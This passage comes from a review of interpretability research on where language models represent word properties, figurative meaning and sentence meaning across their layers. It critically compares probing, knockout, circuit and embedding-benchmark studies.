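The ten models differ in how sharply the information is concentrated in particular layers. RoBERTa-Large, an encoder, has broad profiles, while Qwen3-32B's profile peaks sharply in the middle layers and falls steeply towards both ends. Encoders tend to have slightly broader profiles than decoders, with exceptions in both groups. Tikhomirova and Wulff attribute the differences in breadth more to the individual model than to the architecture.

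The clearest difference is in the upper layers. In decoders, the last fifth of the network contains only 0.86% of the best layers, compared with the 20% expected from an even spread. This fits the idea that a decoder's top layers mainly predict the next token. But the upper layers are not much worse than the best ones. Their selectivity is only 0.07 lower on average, so using them would usually lower the score by about a tenth.

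In encoders, the last fifth of the layers contains 29.66% of the best layers by raw $R^2$ but only 7.41% by selectivity, which subtracts the shuffled score. Whether an encoder's upper layers seem a bad place to look for word properties therefore depends on the measure. For decoders the choice hardly matters, since the last fifth contains only 0.52% of the best layers even by raw $R^2$.

Tikhomirova and Wulff suggest that architecture could explain a conflict in the literature. The studies that found a gradual progression from surface features to meaning mostly used encoders, while the later ones that found meaning concentrated in the middle layers mostly used decoders. But this comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture, because every decoder in it has over 20 times as many parameters as any of the encoders. The models were also trained differently, and some of the encoders are specialised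 for producing text embeddings.

### The same methods with word associations

In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) compared extraction methods by how closely the similarities between a model's hidden states match the word associations the same model produces, rather than by predicting human ratings. They tested eight instruction-tuned decoders with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 5,000 common English nouns.

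In the main task, Schiekiera and colleagues gave the model a noun and 16 candidates and asked it to choose the two most closely related to the noun. Across 313 trials per noun, every other noun appeared once as a candidate. Two nouns, such as "window" and "door", counted as behaviourally similar if the model chose many of the same words for both. For each layer, the researchers calculated the cosine similarity between the hidden states of two nouns, after subtracting the average vector to correct for the narrow cone. They correlated these similarities with the behavioural ones across 500,000 pairs of nouns.

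They extracted the hidden states in four ways. The first two were Tikhomirova and Wulff's template and averaged methods. The third placed the noun in the instructions for the association task with candidates, and the fourth placed it in the instructions for a task in which the model freely names five associated words.

| Extraction method | Mean correlation with choices | Depth of best match |
|---|---|---|
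| Question about the word's meaning | 0.43 | about 30% |
| Instructions for choosing from candidates | 0.46 | about 30% |
| Instructions for free association | 0.46 | about 30% |
| Average over 50 sentences | 0.35 | about 72% |

The depths are averages over the eight models. The models, the nouns and the behaviour are the same in every row, so the large shift in the best layer can only come from the text around the noun and the averaging. This shift is strong evidence that depth depends on the readout. A researcher who had used only one of these methods could have concluded that word meaning appears in early layers or in late ones, depending on the method.

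The prompts' resemblance to the task that produced the choices does not seem to explain why they match better than averaging. The question about meaning also beats averaging, though it is not an association task. The hidden states also match FastText, an older set of fixed word vectors unrelated to the models' behaviour, better with the three prompts (0.21) than with averaging (0.15).

Schiekiera and colleagues suggest that averaging over many sentences mixes a word's senses and topics, which weakens the focus on the word itself. That could explain the weaker match, but it doesn't explain very well why the match comes so much later.

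Averaging did best in Tikhomirova and Wulff's study and worst in this one, probably in part because the two studies read the vectors differently. Unlike cosine similarity, a trained probe can ignore irrelevant directions, so it benefits when averaging removes noise from the relevant ones. With cosine similarity, large differences that remain after averaging, such as those in the typical topics of a word's sentences, can outweigh the useful ones. The best extraction method may therefore depend on how the vectors will be read.

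### Whether the shared order belongs to the models

An obvious objection is that the readout can't explain everything, because different companies trained these models on different data, and the models still agree considerably on which properties come early and which come late. Tikhomirova and Wulff measured this agreement by ranking the properties by centre of mass in each model and correlating the ranks. The table gives the lowest and highest correlations between any two of the five decoders.

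| Extraction method | Using selectivity | Using raw $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated | −0.12 to 0.68 | −0.21 to 0.66 |
| Template | 0.27 to 0.85 | −0.05 to 0.88 |
| Averaged | 0.58 to 0.94 | −0.08 to 0.89 |

With the averaged method and selectivity, the agreement is strong. It is similar among encoders, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.99, and weaker between an encoder and a decoder. Tikhomirova and Wulff write that all correlations exceed 0.30, but their heat map shows 0.23 between DeBERTa and Mistral and 0.24 between DeBERTa and Qwen3. They also report that the agreement holds without the frequency and context-variety measures, which take up 16 of the 58 places and mostly come early. This is true among the decoders, where correlations then range from 0.35 to 0.94, but DeBERTa's correlations with four of the five decoders become slightly negative.

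Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because every correlation compares two models under the same method. If the method biased the results toward a particular order, it would do so in both models. The difference between the table's columns suggests this happens to some extent. Shuffled ratings have no connection to the words, so the shuffled score at each layer should be roughly the same for every property. Subtracting it therefore adds roughly the same curve to all 58 of a model's profiles. This curve largely determines the centre of mass of flat profiles but has little effect on that of steep ones. If the same properties have steep profiles in every model, the subtraction alone could make the models' orders more alike.

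Still, some agreement remains in the raw scores. Every negative value in the template and averaged rows involves GPT-OSS-20B. The other four decoders correlate with one another at 0.43 or more in both rows, whichever score one uses. One can therefore reasonably conclude that most large decoders share an order, provided the words appear in some context.

*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) provides more independent support, since it used no probes, ratings or shuffled labels. Wolfram and Schein ran 2,048 web texts through 24 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For each text, they found the ten texts with the most similar last-token hidden states at each layer, then counted how many of these neighbours two layers had in common.

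For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of ten neighbours, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance. Layer 30 of Llama shared none with layer 10 of the same model, but six with layer 40 of Gemma. More generally, layers at corresponding depths of different models were more alike than layers at different depths, and the difference was statistically significant for every pair of models.

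Models thus seem to pass through a similar sequence of representations, and a method that only compares neighbours is unlikely to have created that sequence. But the sequence may not be one of meanings. Many neighbours at Llama's layer 10 were texts that ended by inviting readers to follow someone on Twitter, which is the sort of similarity one would expect when reading the last token. Wolfram and Schein found no such surface feature at layer 30, though they don't rule one out. They also note that some earlier comparisons of models, using other similarity measures, did not find the pattern.

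Bouwens, in *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, probed four instruction-tuned models for the kind of task a prompt contains. In all four, spatial navigation and logical reasoning became decodable earlier than some other categories. The models differed in their late layers, where accuracy dropped in Mistral-7B. The finer details of the order are uncertain because the study used only 215 prompts for 16 categories.

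Two models can follow the same processing sequence but reach the same point at different depths. In the ice-climbing example, one pair of matching layers is 31% of the way up Llama and 48% of the way up Gemma, while the later pair is at 94% and 95%. Wolfram and Schein describe the sequence as stretched and squeezed to fit each model. A boundary 40% of the way up one decoder could therefore be at a different depth in another.

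An average order also doesn't have to hold for every word. Tenney and colleagues applied probes across the layers of BERT-base to a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked Toronto in the playoffs". The probes first classified "Toronto" as a place, then identified it as the thing being smoked, and then reclassified it as an organisation, the team. On average, BERT resolves a name's type before its role in the sentence, but here the correct type appeared only after the role, which seems to have prompted the correction.

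## How early figurative meaning appears

Several experiments find signs of figurative meaning in the first quarter of the network. This is earlier than we would expect if a model represents a word's general properties first and its meaning in the sentence later, because figurative meaning depends on the sentence and often overrides the word's ordinary meaning.

Part of the disagreement comes from grouping idioms with new metaphors. "Kick the bucket" is a fixed idiom, so a model can store its meaning much as it stores the meaning of a word, and then only has to recognise the phrase. A new metaphor has no stored meaning. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) gives the example of "arrested" water and notes that people need more effort to understand such metaphors because they have to connect two ideas in an unfamiliar way. It also matters whether an experiment measures retrieving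 a figurative reading or selecting it. A model might retrieve "die" as soon as it reaches "bucket", but determine only several layers later whether somebody died or kicked a container.

### One noun in two sentences

Ghosh and Jiang took 600 nouns with concreteness ratings above 4.5 and had GPT-5.1 write a literal and a figurative sentence for each. "Roof", for example, appears in one sentence about storm damage and in another about a policy that "put a roof on employee salaries". Two people checked the sentences and accepted all 600 literal ones and 572 figurative ones. The researchers discarded 14 cases where the noun merely had a different dictionary sense, as in "square root", and used 500 pairs.

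They then applied the same kind of probe as in their Wikipedia experiment, which predicts a noun's norm from the last token of a question about it. For each layer $\ell$, they subtracted the norm from the prediction and averaged the result over the $n$ = 500 sentences of each kind:

$$\delta^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(C^{(\ell)}_{\text{pred},i} - C_{\text{static},i}\right)$$

Here $C_{\text{static}}$ is the norm and $C_{\text{pred}}$ is the probe's prediction. In all four models, $\delta$ was positive for literal sentences and negative for figurative ones. The two curves separated as early as layer 2, 6% of the way up Llama-3.1-8B, and stayed apart through the last layer.

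This is better evidence than the falling correlation with the norms. Both sentences in a pair have the same noun, so subtracting one value of $\delta$ from the other cancels the norm and leaves only the difference in predictions. A probe that had memorised the norm for "roof" would predict the same value for both sentences, so memorisation can't explain the difference. It must come from something in the sentences, though not necessarily from the meaning of "roof".

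### Abstract words nearby

The sentence about salaries also contains "policy", "employee" and "overpayment", while the one about the storm contains "damaged" and "repairs". Words tend to occur near others that are similarly concrete or abstract. A probe trained on Wikipedia sentences can therefore improve its predictions by using the surrounding words, even if every noun in the training data has its ordinary meaning.

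Suppose the probe's prediction is 80% the noun's own norm and 20% the average norm of the other words. If the other words average 4 in the literal sentence and 2.5 in the figurative one, the predictions differ by 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 points, even though nothing in the model has reinterpreted the noun. The last token can collect information about all these words in a single attention step, so this effect would appear in the first layers, where the observed gap also appears.

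The positive $\delta$ for literal sentences also suggests that wording matters. Regression probes normally pull extreme cases towards the average, so they should predict less than the norm for nouns rated above 4.5, but in the literal sentences they predicted more. GPT-5.1 was instructed to make a "highly concrete (or sensory)" use of each noun, and it may have surrounded the nouns with more tangible words than Wikipedia usually does.

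One control would be to keep both sentences but predict the concreteness of an unrelated noun, such as "spoon". If the predicted concreteness of "spoon" also fell after the sentence about salaries, the surrounding words would explain at least part of the gap. Another control would be to vary whether the noun is literal or figurative separately from whether its neighbours are concrete or abstract. "Regulations require a window" is literal with an abstract neighbour, while "The surgeon had a short window" is figurative with a concrete one. An effect of figurative meaning should remain when the neighbours are equally concrete. For similar reasons, *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) examines whether metaphor-understanding datasets made by replacing words contain biases that explain models' high scores.

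The results for verbs are weaker. Ghosh and Jiang compared sentences like "He grasped the ball" and "He grasped the opportunity" in Llama-3.1-8B. The probe predicted higher concreteness for the literal uses at every layer, but the gap was smaller than for nouns and shrank after the early layers. They suggest that figurative use changes a verb's concreteness less than a noun's. The gap may also be smaller because concreteness norms vary less for verbs than for nouns, which gives the probe a narrower range of values to predict.

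The surrounding words should differ in concreteness for verbs too, so the weak result for verbs is slight evidence against the idea that the surrounding words explain everything. But a probe trained on verbs might give those words less weight. Either way, if figurative meaning built up with depth, one would not expect the gap to be largest in the early layers.

### A single direction for concreteness

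The same study contains the main evidence for later growth. Ghosh and Jiang looked for a "concreteness axis", a single direction in the hidden states that separates concrete uses from abstract ones throughout the network.

They selected 2,256 Wikipedia sentences about nouns with norms of at least 4 and 2,116 about nouns with norms of at most 2. At each layer, they averaged the last-token hidden states for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

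$$w^{(\ell)} = \mu^{(\ell)}_{\text{high}} - \mu^{(\ell)}_{\text{low}}$$

This difference of means points from abstract nouns towards concrete ones at layer $\ell$. A model with 32 layers gives 32 such vectors. They stacked these as the rows of a matrix $W$ and applied singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that best summarise the rows. The first right singular vector, $v$, is the unit vector that maximises

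$$\|Wv\|^2 = \sum_{\ell}\left(w^{(\ell)}\cdot v\right)^2.$$

They scored a sentence at any layer by projecting its hidden state onto this one vector, $s = v \cdot h^{(\ell)}$. They then tested how well the scores separated the literal sentences from the figurative ones in the 500 pairs.

The AUROC was around 0.90 from the middle layers to the last in all four models. Separation along the axis begins around the middle in Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma2, and earlier in GPT-OSS-20B. Ghosh and Jiang attribute the difference to GPT-OSS's mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the model's feed-forward networks. They conclude that models compress concreteness into one direction in their later layers.

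The axis works on these sentences even though it comes from different nouns with different norms, not from literal and figurative uses of the same noun. However, abstract nouns usually appear in sentences with other abstract words, so the axis may partly measure how abstract the whole sentence is.

### Whether the axis favours later layers

The low scores in early layers may be a result of how the axis was built. Ghosh and Jiang describe stacking the difference vectors but mention no step that gives them equal length. The quantity that $v$ maximises can also be written as

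$$\sum_{\ell}\|w^{(\ell)}\|^2\cos^2\theta_\ell$$

where $\theta_\ell$ is the angle between $v$ and the difference vector at layer $\ell$. A layer whose vector is twice as long therefore has four times the influence on the axis.

Hidden states get longer with depth because each layer adds to the existing state. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reports rapid growth in Llama 3.1 70B. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that, across the layers it analysed, the length grew by a factor of 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base but only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B. If the difference vectors grow at the same rate, the last of these layers would have about 19 times the influence of the first in Qwen, and a little over twice the influence in Gemma.

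An example with two layers and two dimensions shows the effect. The early difference vector is (1, 0), and the late one is (2.4, 3.2), which is four times as long and 53 degrees from the first. The axis computed from the unscaled vectors has a cosine of almost 1 with the late vector but only 0.62 with the early one. Scaling both vectors to length 1 first puts the axis halfway between them, with a cosine of 0.89 to each.

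Without scaling, early layers can score poorly just because they represent concreteness in a different direction from later ones. The $\delta$ experiment suggests this is happening, since a probe trained separately at each layer already finds a difference at layer 2. But vector length may be only part of the explanation. If Gemma2-9B's hidden states grow as little as those of its smaller relative, length should matter less in that model, yet its separation also starts around the middle layers.

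Equal lengths wouldn't remove the bias completely, because the axis would still lie closest to the direction most layers share. The simplest solution is to compute a separate difference vector for each layer and test it on new sentences. If early layers still scored near 0.5, that would be good evidence that the distinction develops later. The current curve shows when the representation lines up with the direction used in later layers, which may happen well after the literal and figurative sentences first become distinguishable.

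Ghosh and Jiang also tried axes with two, three and four dimensions, which did worse in the middle and later layers. Ghosh and Jiang consider this further evidence that concreteness occupies a single direction. But they averaged a sentence's scores across the dimensions, and the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so a second direction that separates the sentences just as well could cancel out the first. A small classifier trained on all the scores would be a better test.

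### Disabling layers at an idiom

The experiments so far measure what can be decoded. In *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, Oh, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead altered the model's internal computations and measured how its predictions changed. Most of their results come from Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, and they repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models.

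They chose 245 idioms whose literal readings people had judged plausible, and put each into a sentence like "He would kick the bucket because he was so". The model's next word indicates how it has interpreted the idiom. "Old" or "sick" suggests that he died, while "angry" suggests that he kicked something. To find suitable words for each idiom, they gave a larger Llama model a figurative paraphrase ("He would die because he was so") and a literal one ("He would kick the container because he was so"). They kept the 20 tokens whose probability rose most from the literal paraphrase to the figurative one, and the 20 whose probability fell most. The figurative score $F$ is the total probability of the first 20 tokens, and the literal score $L$ is that of the other 20.

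The researchers disabled one component at a time, which is called a knockout. They replaced the output of attention or of the feed-forward network in a single layer with its average over all the idiom sentences, but only at the idiom's own tokens. Knockouts mattered in layers 0 to 3, the first quarter of the model. Knocking out attention made the largest difference at layer 1, where $F$ fell by 0.30 and $L$ rose by 0.16. After layer 4, knockouts had almost no effect.

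Knocking out layer 0 also disrupted the paraphrases, but knocking out layer 1 had a much larger effect on the idioms than on the paraphrases, so general damage to the sentence doesn't explain the result. Oh and colleagues conclude that the early layers retrieve the figurative meaning and suppress the literal one. The evidence for retrieval is strong, but the evidence for suppression is weaker because the probabilities add up to 1. When the figurative words lose 0.30, other words have to gain it, and the literal words are natural candidates because "kick" and "bucket" are still in the text.

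They also infer from the lack of effect after layer 4 that later tokens no longer use the idiom's hidden states. That doesn't follow, because a knockout removes only what one component adds at one layer. Later tokens can still use everything that earlier layers added to the hidden state. The result shows only that the prediction needs little of what the later layers add to the idiom's hidden states.

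Part of this may apply to any text. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B hardly affected predictions for later tokens, though it did affect the current prediction. But the cut-off for idioms in Llama-3.2-1B comes much earlier, at about a quarter of the depth.

In another test, Oh and colleagues copied activations from the idiom into the literal paraphrase. These activations came from the early feed-forward networks and the 20 attention heads (attention units that work in parallel in each layer) that seemed most important for the figurative reading. This raised $F$ by 0.17 on average and lowered $L$ by 0.29, while copying random components changed both by less than 0.01. The effect varied widely between idioms, with standard deviations of 0.49 for $F$ and 0.58 for $L$.

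The comparison with random components is a fairly weak test. Of the 20 selected heads, 18 are in layers 0 to 3, but only 4 of the 20 random ones are. Since later layers hardly matter at the idiom's tokens, most of the random heads had little chance of producing an effect. Choosing random heads from the same layers would show whether the selected heads matter more than other early heads.

### Choosing between the readings

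Early retrieval doesn't commit the model to the figurative reading. In layers 4 to 10, about a third to two thirds of the way through the model, the hidden state at "because", the token right after the idiom, strongly influences which reading prevails. When Oh and colleagues replaced it with the state from the figurative paraphrase, $F$ rose by up to 0.17. Using the state from the literal paraphrase instead raised $L$ by up to 0.13 and lowered $F$ by 0.10.

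To find out what reaches the prediction by other routes, they replaced the states at the idiom while restoring the original state at "because". States from the figurative paraphrase, which removes the literal wording, lowered $L$ by up to 0.25, while states from the literal paraphrase lowered $F$ by only 0.10. They conclude that a parallel route carries mainly the literal meaning directly from the idiom to the prediction. The route may be partly indirect, because "he" and "was", which come between "because" and the last token, could also pass information along. Either way, the literal reading remains available after the model has retrieved the figurative one.

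The team then added a sentence before the idiom to favour one reading. For example, "His breath rattled after every step" favoured the meaning of dying. The table shows the largest changes from early knockouts at the idiom in Llama-3.2-1B.

| Preceding sentence favours | Component knocked out | Change in $F$ | Change in $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative reading | Feed-forward network | −0.62 | +0.66 |
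| Figurative reading | Attention | −0.33 | +0.48 |
| Literal reading | Feed-forward network | −0.33 | +0.09 |
| Literal reading | Attention | −0.32 | +0.16 |

The model still retrieves the figurative meaning when the context favours the literal one, since knockouts still lower $F$. But attention in layers 3 to 7 has the opposite effect in these contexts. Knocking it out raises $F$ and lowers $L$, so these layers normally strengthen the literal reading. They seem to correct an idiomatic reading that doesn't fit the context.

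Context also has an effect much earlier. Making the idiom's tokens attend to the opposite context shifted predictions starting at layer 0 if the original context was figurative, and in layers 2 to 6 if it was literal. All these figures come from cases where context moved the model's predictions in the expected direction, so they don't measure how often disambiguation succeeds.

Another measurement also fits a gradual process. Oh and colleagues converted the outputs of the model's components at the end of the idiom directly into word probabilities. The effect of context became clear from about layer 8 for attention and layer 10 for the feed-forward networks, roughly halfway up the model or later. The knockouts show that the model retrieves the figurative meaning earlier, in the first quarter of its layers, so someone who looked only at these probabilities might wrongly conclude that it interprets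 idioms in its upper half.

For idioms, a mild version of the staged view still holds up, in which early layers retrieve a familiar reading and later layers weigh it against the context. The strict version, in which literal meaning always comes before figurative meaning, is wrong.

### Idiom circuits in Gemma 2 2B

In *Anatomy of an Idiom*, Gomes (2025) reached a similar conclusion about early retrieval with a different method. Gomes searched the 26-layer model Gemma 2 2B for the circuit behind each of eight idioms, which is the smallest set of connections the model needs to represent the idiom's figurative meaning.

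Gomes paraphrased "That was a piece of cake" as "That was easy" and also wrote unidiomatic variants, such as "That was a slice of cake". The cosine similarity between the last tokens of the idiom and of "That was easy" reached about 0.6 by layer 4, while the variants stayed below about 0.45. The narrow cone raises all the similarities, but comparing them at the same layer largely deals with this problem.

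The next step was to replace connections in the idiom's computation with those from a variant, one at a time, and keep only those whose replacement noticeably changed the similarity. Most of the important attention between the idiom's words was in layers 0 to 2. The figurative meaning emerged in layers 3 to 5, presumably through processing at individual tokens. Almost all of this happened at the idiom's last token, which makes sense because "piece of" could still continue in many ways. This also fits Feucht and colleagues' earlier finding that information about token identity drops sharply at the end of a multi-token word or name.

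One attention head in layer 2 contributed to six of the eight idioms, but it doesn't seem to recognise idioms in general. It matched "kicked" strongly with "bucket" and "hit" with "sack", and responded much less to mixed pairs like "kicked" and "sack", as one would expect if the model had learned each idiom separately.

Gomes stopped the circuit search for each idiom at layer 4 or 5, where the similarity no longer improved relative to the variants, so the circuits can't show that later layers are unimportant. The evidence for early processing comes from the similarity curve, and the circuits show how the model reaches that point. The idioms appeared without any context favouring the literal reading, so the study concerns how the model retrieves a figurative meaning, not how it chooses between the figurative and literal meanings.

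### How changes spread over layers

The evidence from studies of metaphor is less clear. In *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Chakrabarti, Johnson-Leung and colleagues (2026) asked whether a metaphor changes how the layers update a word's hidden state. They tested five models on 25 pairs of sentences such as "The weight crushed the box" and "The news crushed her hopes".

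Their measure, conditional scale entropy, takes several steps. They first averaged the difference between metaphorical and literal updates over all pairs and layers, which gave one direction. Projecting the hidden states for "crushed" onto this direction turns the word's path through the model into a single curve over depth. They then compared the curve with short waves of different widths, centred on each layer in turn. A narrow wave picks up changes over a layer or two, and a wide one picks up gradual changes over many layers. If $p_j$ is the share of the curve's energy at width $j$, the entropy at that layer is

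$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j.$$

If four widths have equal shares of the energy, $H$ is log 4, or about 1.39. If one width has 97% of the energy and the others have 1% each, $H$ is only about 0.17. A high value means quick and gradual changes are both present. Doubling every update leaves the shares unchanged, so $H$ depends on the pattern of the updates and not on their overall size.

In all five models, entropy was significantly higher for metaphors over a continuous range of layers.

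| Model | Number of layers | Range with higher entropy, relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 17–67% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 21–54% |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 0–33% |
| Llama-2 7B | 32 | 16–34% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24 | 0–54% |

Chakrabarti and colleagues describe these ranges as early to middle depth. The differences are small. In GPT-2 Medium, entropy lies between 2.2 and 3.1, and metaphors raise it by an average of 0.017 within the affected range.

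The ranges are also a poor guide to when metaphorical meaning appears. The widest waves cover the whole network, so the entropy at layer 5 depends partly on what happens in much later layers. The range can also shift after a small change in the chosen direction. The researchers tested 200 more pairs from ordinary texts on GPT-2 Medium. The higher entropy appeared at positions 0 to 4 with the direction from the original 25 pairs, and at positions 5 to 10 with a direction calculated from the new pairs. The two directions were nearly the same, with a cosine of 0.964. The researchers consider the second result a confirmation because it falls within the range they had found before.

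The study included two controls, neither of which is entirely convincing. One compared simple and complex literal sentences, such as "The knife cut the bread" and "The surgeon cut through the multiple layers of tissue", and found no difference in entropy. But most of the added complexity comes after "cut", where the causal mask hides it. The other compared metaphors with literal statements of the same meaning, such as "She is a lightning bolt" and "She is very fast". Entropy was higher for the metaphors, but this comparison is also between a noun and an adjective.

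Neither control accounts for the abstractness of neighbouring words. Up to "crushed", the sentences differ only in the words "weight" and "news". A literal sentence with an abstract subject would help to show whether the effect comes from the metaphor or from the abstract word before "crushed".

### Metaphors without a stored meaning

Most of the figurative language in these studies is familiar. The idioms are fixed expressions, and Ghosh and Jiang's sentences include stock phrases like "corporate ladder" and "chain of events". A model could recognise many of them from a few neighbouring words, so early separation may reflect retrieval of memorised phrases. Sorting the 500 pairs by how common each figurative phrase is in ordinary text would show whether the rarer ones separate in later layers.

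The 200 natural pairs in Chakrabarti and colleagues' study are mostly conventional metaphors too. Their effect was about half as large as that of the 25 more vivid pairs ($d$ of 0.17 against 0.34, where $d$ is the average difference divided by its standard deviation). The researchers suggest that familiar metaphors need less processing, which is plausible, but natural sentences also vary more in other ways, and this would reduce $d$ too. The two sets affect overlapping ranges of layers, so the results don't show that vivid metaphors take longer to process.

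Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026), in *The Geometry of Metaphor*, provide more direct evidence about new metaphors. For one dataset, they took creative metaphors written by people, removed the idioms and shortened the rest to sentences like "The breeze is ice". Another dataset used adjectives in more conventional ways, as in "The wit is dry". The models had to label each sentence as literal or metaphoric.

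To find where a model held the information needed for its label, the researchers copied hidden states from one sentence into another and measured how much the label changed. The full stop after the sentence was an important position, along with the changed word and the end of the prompt. For conventional adjectives, the most influential layer at the full stop was 11 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B (34% of the way up), 19 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B (45%) and 52 of 80 in Qwen-2.5-72B (65%). For the creative metaphors, they intervened at layers 11, 20 and 54 of the same models. Novelty therefore made little difference to the depth, although the researchers located these layers with very few example sentences.

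All these layers are deeper than those where Oh and colleagues, and also Gomes, found models retrieving idioms. This could mean that models take longer to work out a metaphor than to retrieve a stored phrase. But the studies also intervened at different positions. The idiom knockouts were at the idiom's own tokens, while Li and colleagues found these layers at a full stop, where the model has to collect the meaning from the words before it. When Oh and colleagues intervened at "because", which also follows the figurative phrase, the influential layers were again around the middle.

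Running the same knockouts on a sentence like "The breeze is ice because it is so" would help separate these explanations. If the knockouts had an effect only in the first quarter of the layers, as they do for idioms, the later depths would mainly reflect the layers needed to carry the meaning to another token. If knockouts at "ice" itself had an effect in layers nearer the middle, new metaphors would seem to need more processing than stored idioms.

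## Whether representations get worse in the middle layers

Several of the curves described so far fall somewhere after the early layers, and it is tempting to treat them all as signs that the model's representations deteriorate there. But the curves measure different things, and each can fall while the others hold steady:

- The correlation with concreteness norms falls in Ghosh and Jiang's experiment, possibly because deeper layers represent the sentence better.
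- Accuracy at separating a word's senses falls in Llama 2 at the word itself, while it still rises at other positions.
- Token identity and sentence meaning may both become harder to read at the same depth and then recover. This is the mid-depth valley.
- The hidden states of a text may vary along fewer directions. This is the compression valley. It concerns the shape of the representation rather than its content, since a few directions could hold everything a task needs.

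Only the mid-depth valley would mean that the middle layers are worse in general, because those layers would no longer represent the word's meaning well and would not yet represent the sentence's context well.

### Token identity around the middle

Rizwan and colleagues report a mid-depth valley at 40–60% of a model's depth. They used the same versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and the same two embedding models (Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B), as in their triplet test.

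To test token identity, they ran Wikipedia passages of 50 tokens through each model and trained a linear probe at every layer. The probe turns the hidden state into a new vector and is correct if the closest row of the model's own embedding table belongs to the token at that position. So at "window", it has to recover the vector that the model started with. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around the middle, partly recovered, then dropped again near the last layer.

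The lexeme probes of Li and Subramani offer a check on this, since they used different models and text and another way of fitting the probe. They show a dip in word identity in some decoders but not all. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy is 88.3% a quarter of the way through the layers, 75.5% halfway and 80.8% at three quarters. Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B have the same dip. Llama-3-8B has none, and in Pythia-6.9B and the GPT-2 models accuracy keeps falling.

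The loss also seems fairly narrow. In the three models with a dip, accuracy on the word's inflection falls by only about one point between a quarter and half of the depth. Selectivity for lexemes doesn't fall at all, so the loss mainly concerns the exact word form, as in the overall trend with depth.

The middle layers may still encode some of the form in a way that a linear probe reads less well. With a small non-linear probe, OLMo-2-7B's score recovers by only 1.2 points after the middle, compared with 5.3 with the linear probe. Qwen2.5-7B's score doesn't recover at all, because it has fallen less by then. In Gemma-2-2B, the dip is nearly as large as with the linear probe. So in two of the three models, the linear probe's dip partly reflects how the middle layers arrange the information.

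### Sentence meaning around the middle

Rizwan and colleagues measured sentence meaning with the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a collection of tasks for vectors that represent whole texts. Some tasks use the vectors directly. Semantic similarity tasks, for example, test whether sentences that people consider alike have similar vectors, and retrieval tasks test whether a query's vector is close to those of the documents that answer it. Classification tasks train a small classifier on the vectors to sort texts by topic or intent.

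Scores on classification, pair classification, retrieval and semantic similarity rose through the early layers, fell in the middle layers and recovered towards the final ones. Clustering scores were noisy but mostly rose with depth. Scores on reranking, which puts a short list of candidates in order, stayed about the same at every layer.

The exceptions are weak evidence either way. Only two datasets tested reranking, and the first layers do as well as the last on that task, so it provides little evidence about the effect of depth. For clustering, Rizwan and colleagues suspect that the result comes from the scoring method, in which a slight change in the vectors can move a text from one cluster to another.

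A bigger difficulty is that the paper describes sentence meaning in the middle layers inconsistently, as degrading in one place, as stagnating in another and as "nearly constant" in its conclusion. For the two embedding models, scores in these layers stay level or improve slowly, then rise sharply. A plateau would mean that the middle layers add little, which is a much weaker claim than that they make the representation worse.

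The paper also includes a test on single words. For the two Gemma models, the team trained linear probes to identify which of 1,000 common word senses a word had in SemCor, a collection of texts with a dictionary sense marked for each word. Accuracy fell at intermediate depths and then partly recovered. The drop may not reflect a loss of meaning, because most of the 1,000 senses belong to different words and the probe first has to recognise the word. If the word's identity becomes harder to read, accuracy will fall even if the layer separates the senses of "bank" just as well. A probe that only had to choose between senses of the same word would avoid this problem.

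### Middle layers that beat the last layer

Other researchers reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the middle layers. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, ran 32 MTEB tasks on the vectors from every layer of several models, including Pythia and Llama 3. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

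Their count of tasks is weaker evidence than it seems. The same group's earlier paper, *Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024), reports that in Pythia 410M, which has 24 layers, the last layer was not the best on 96.6% of tasks. If all the layers were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, a layer other than the last would still be best on 23 out of 24 tasks, or about 96%. The size of the gain is better evidence. In the same model, the average score was 49.8% for the last layer and 53.3% for the best one, although choosing the best layer after seeing the scores inflates this difference somewhat.

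None of this rules out a dip in the middle layers. Suppose a model scores 50 at 20% of its depth, 56 at 35%, 54 at 50%, 58 at 80% and 52 at the last layer. The score dips in the middle, but its lowest point there is still two points above the last layer, and the best intermediate layer is six points above it. Rizwan and colleagues also found that the last layer was often not the best.

The two groups disagree about which layers are best. Rizwan and colleagues found the highest scores in the last few layers, while Skean and colleagues often found them around the middle. They also disagree about compression. Skean and colleagues suggest that the middle layers do well because they discard irrelevant detail, but Rizwan and colleagues call those layers "maximally compressed but not maximally meaningful".

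Different tasks could explain part of the disagreement about the best layers. The later study found no dip for clustering or reranking, which make up ten of the 32 tasks in *Layer by Layer*. It did find a dip for retrieval, which *Layer by Layer* doesn't test. Averaging over tasks can also hide dips that occur at slightly different depths. Ten datasets appear in both studies, including one for classifying banking queries and three for sentence similarity, so plotting the scores at each layer for those ten, on the same models, would show whether any disagreement remains.

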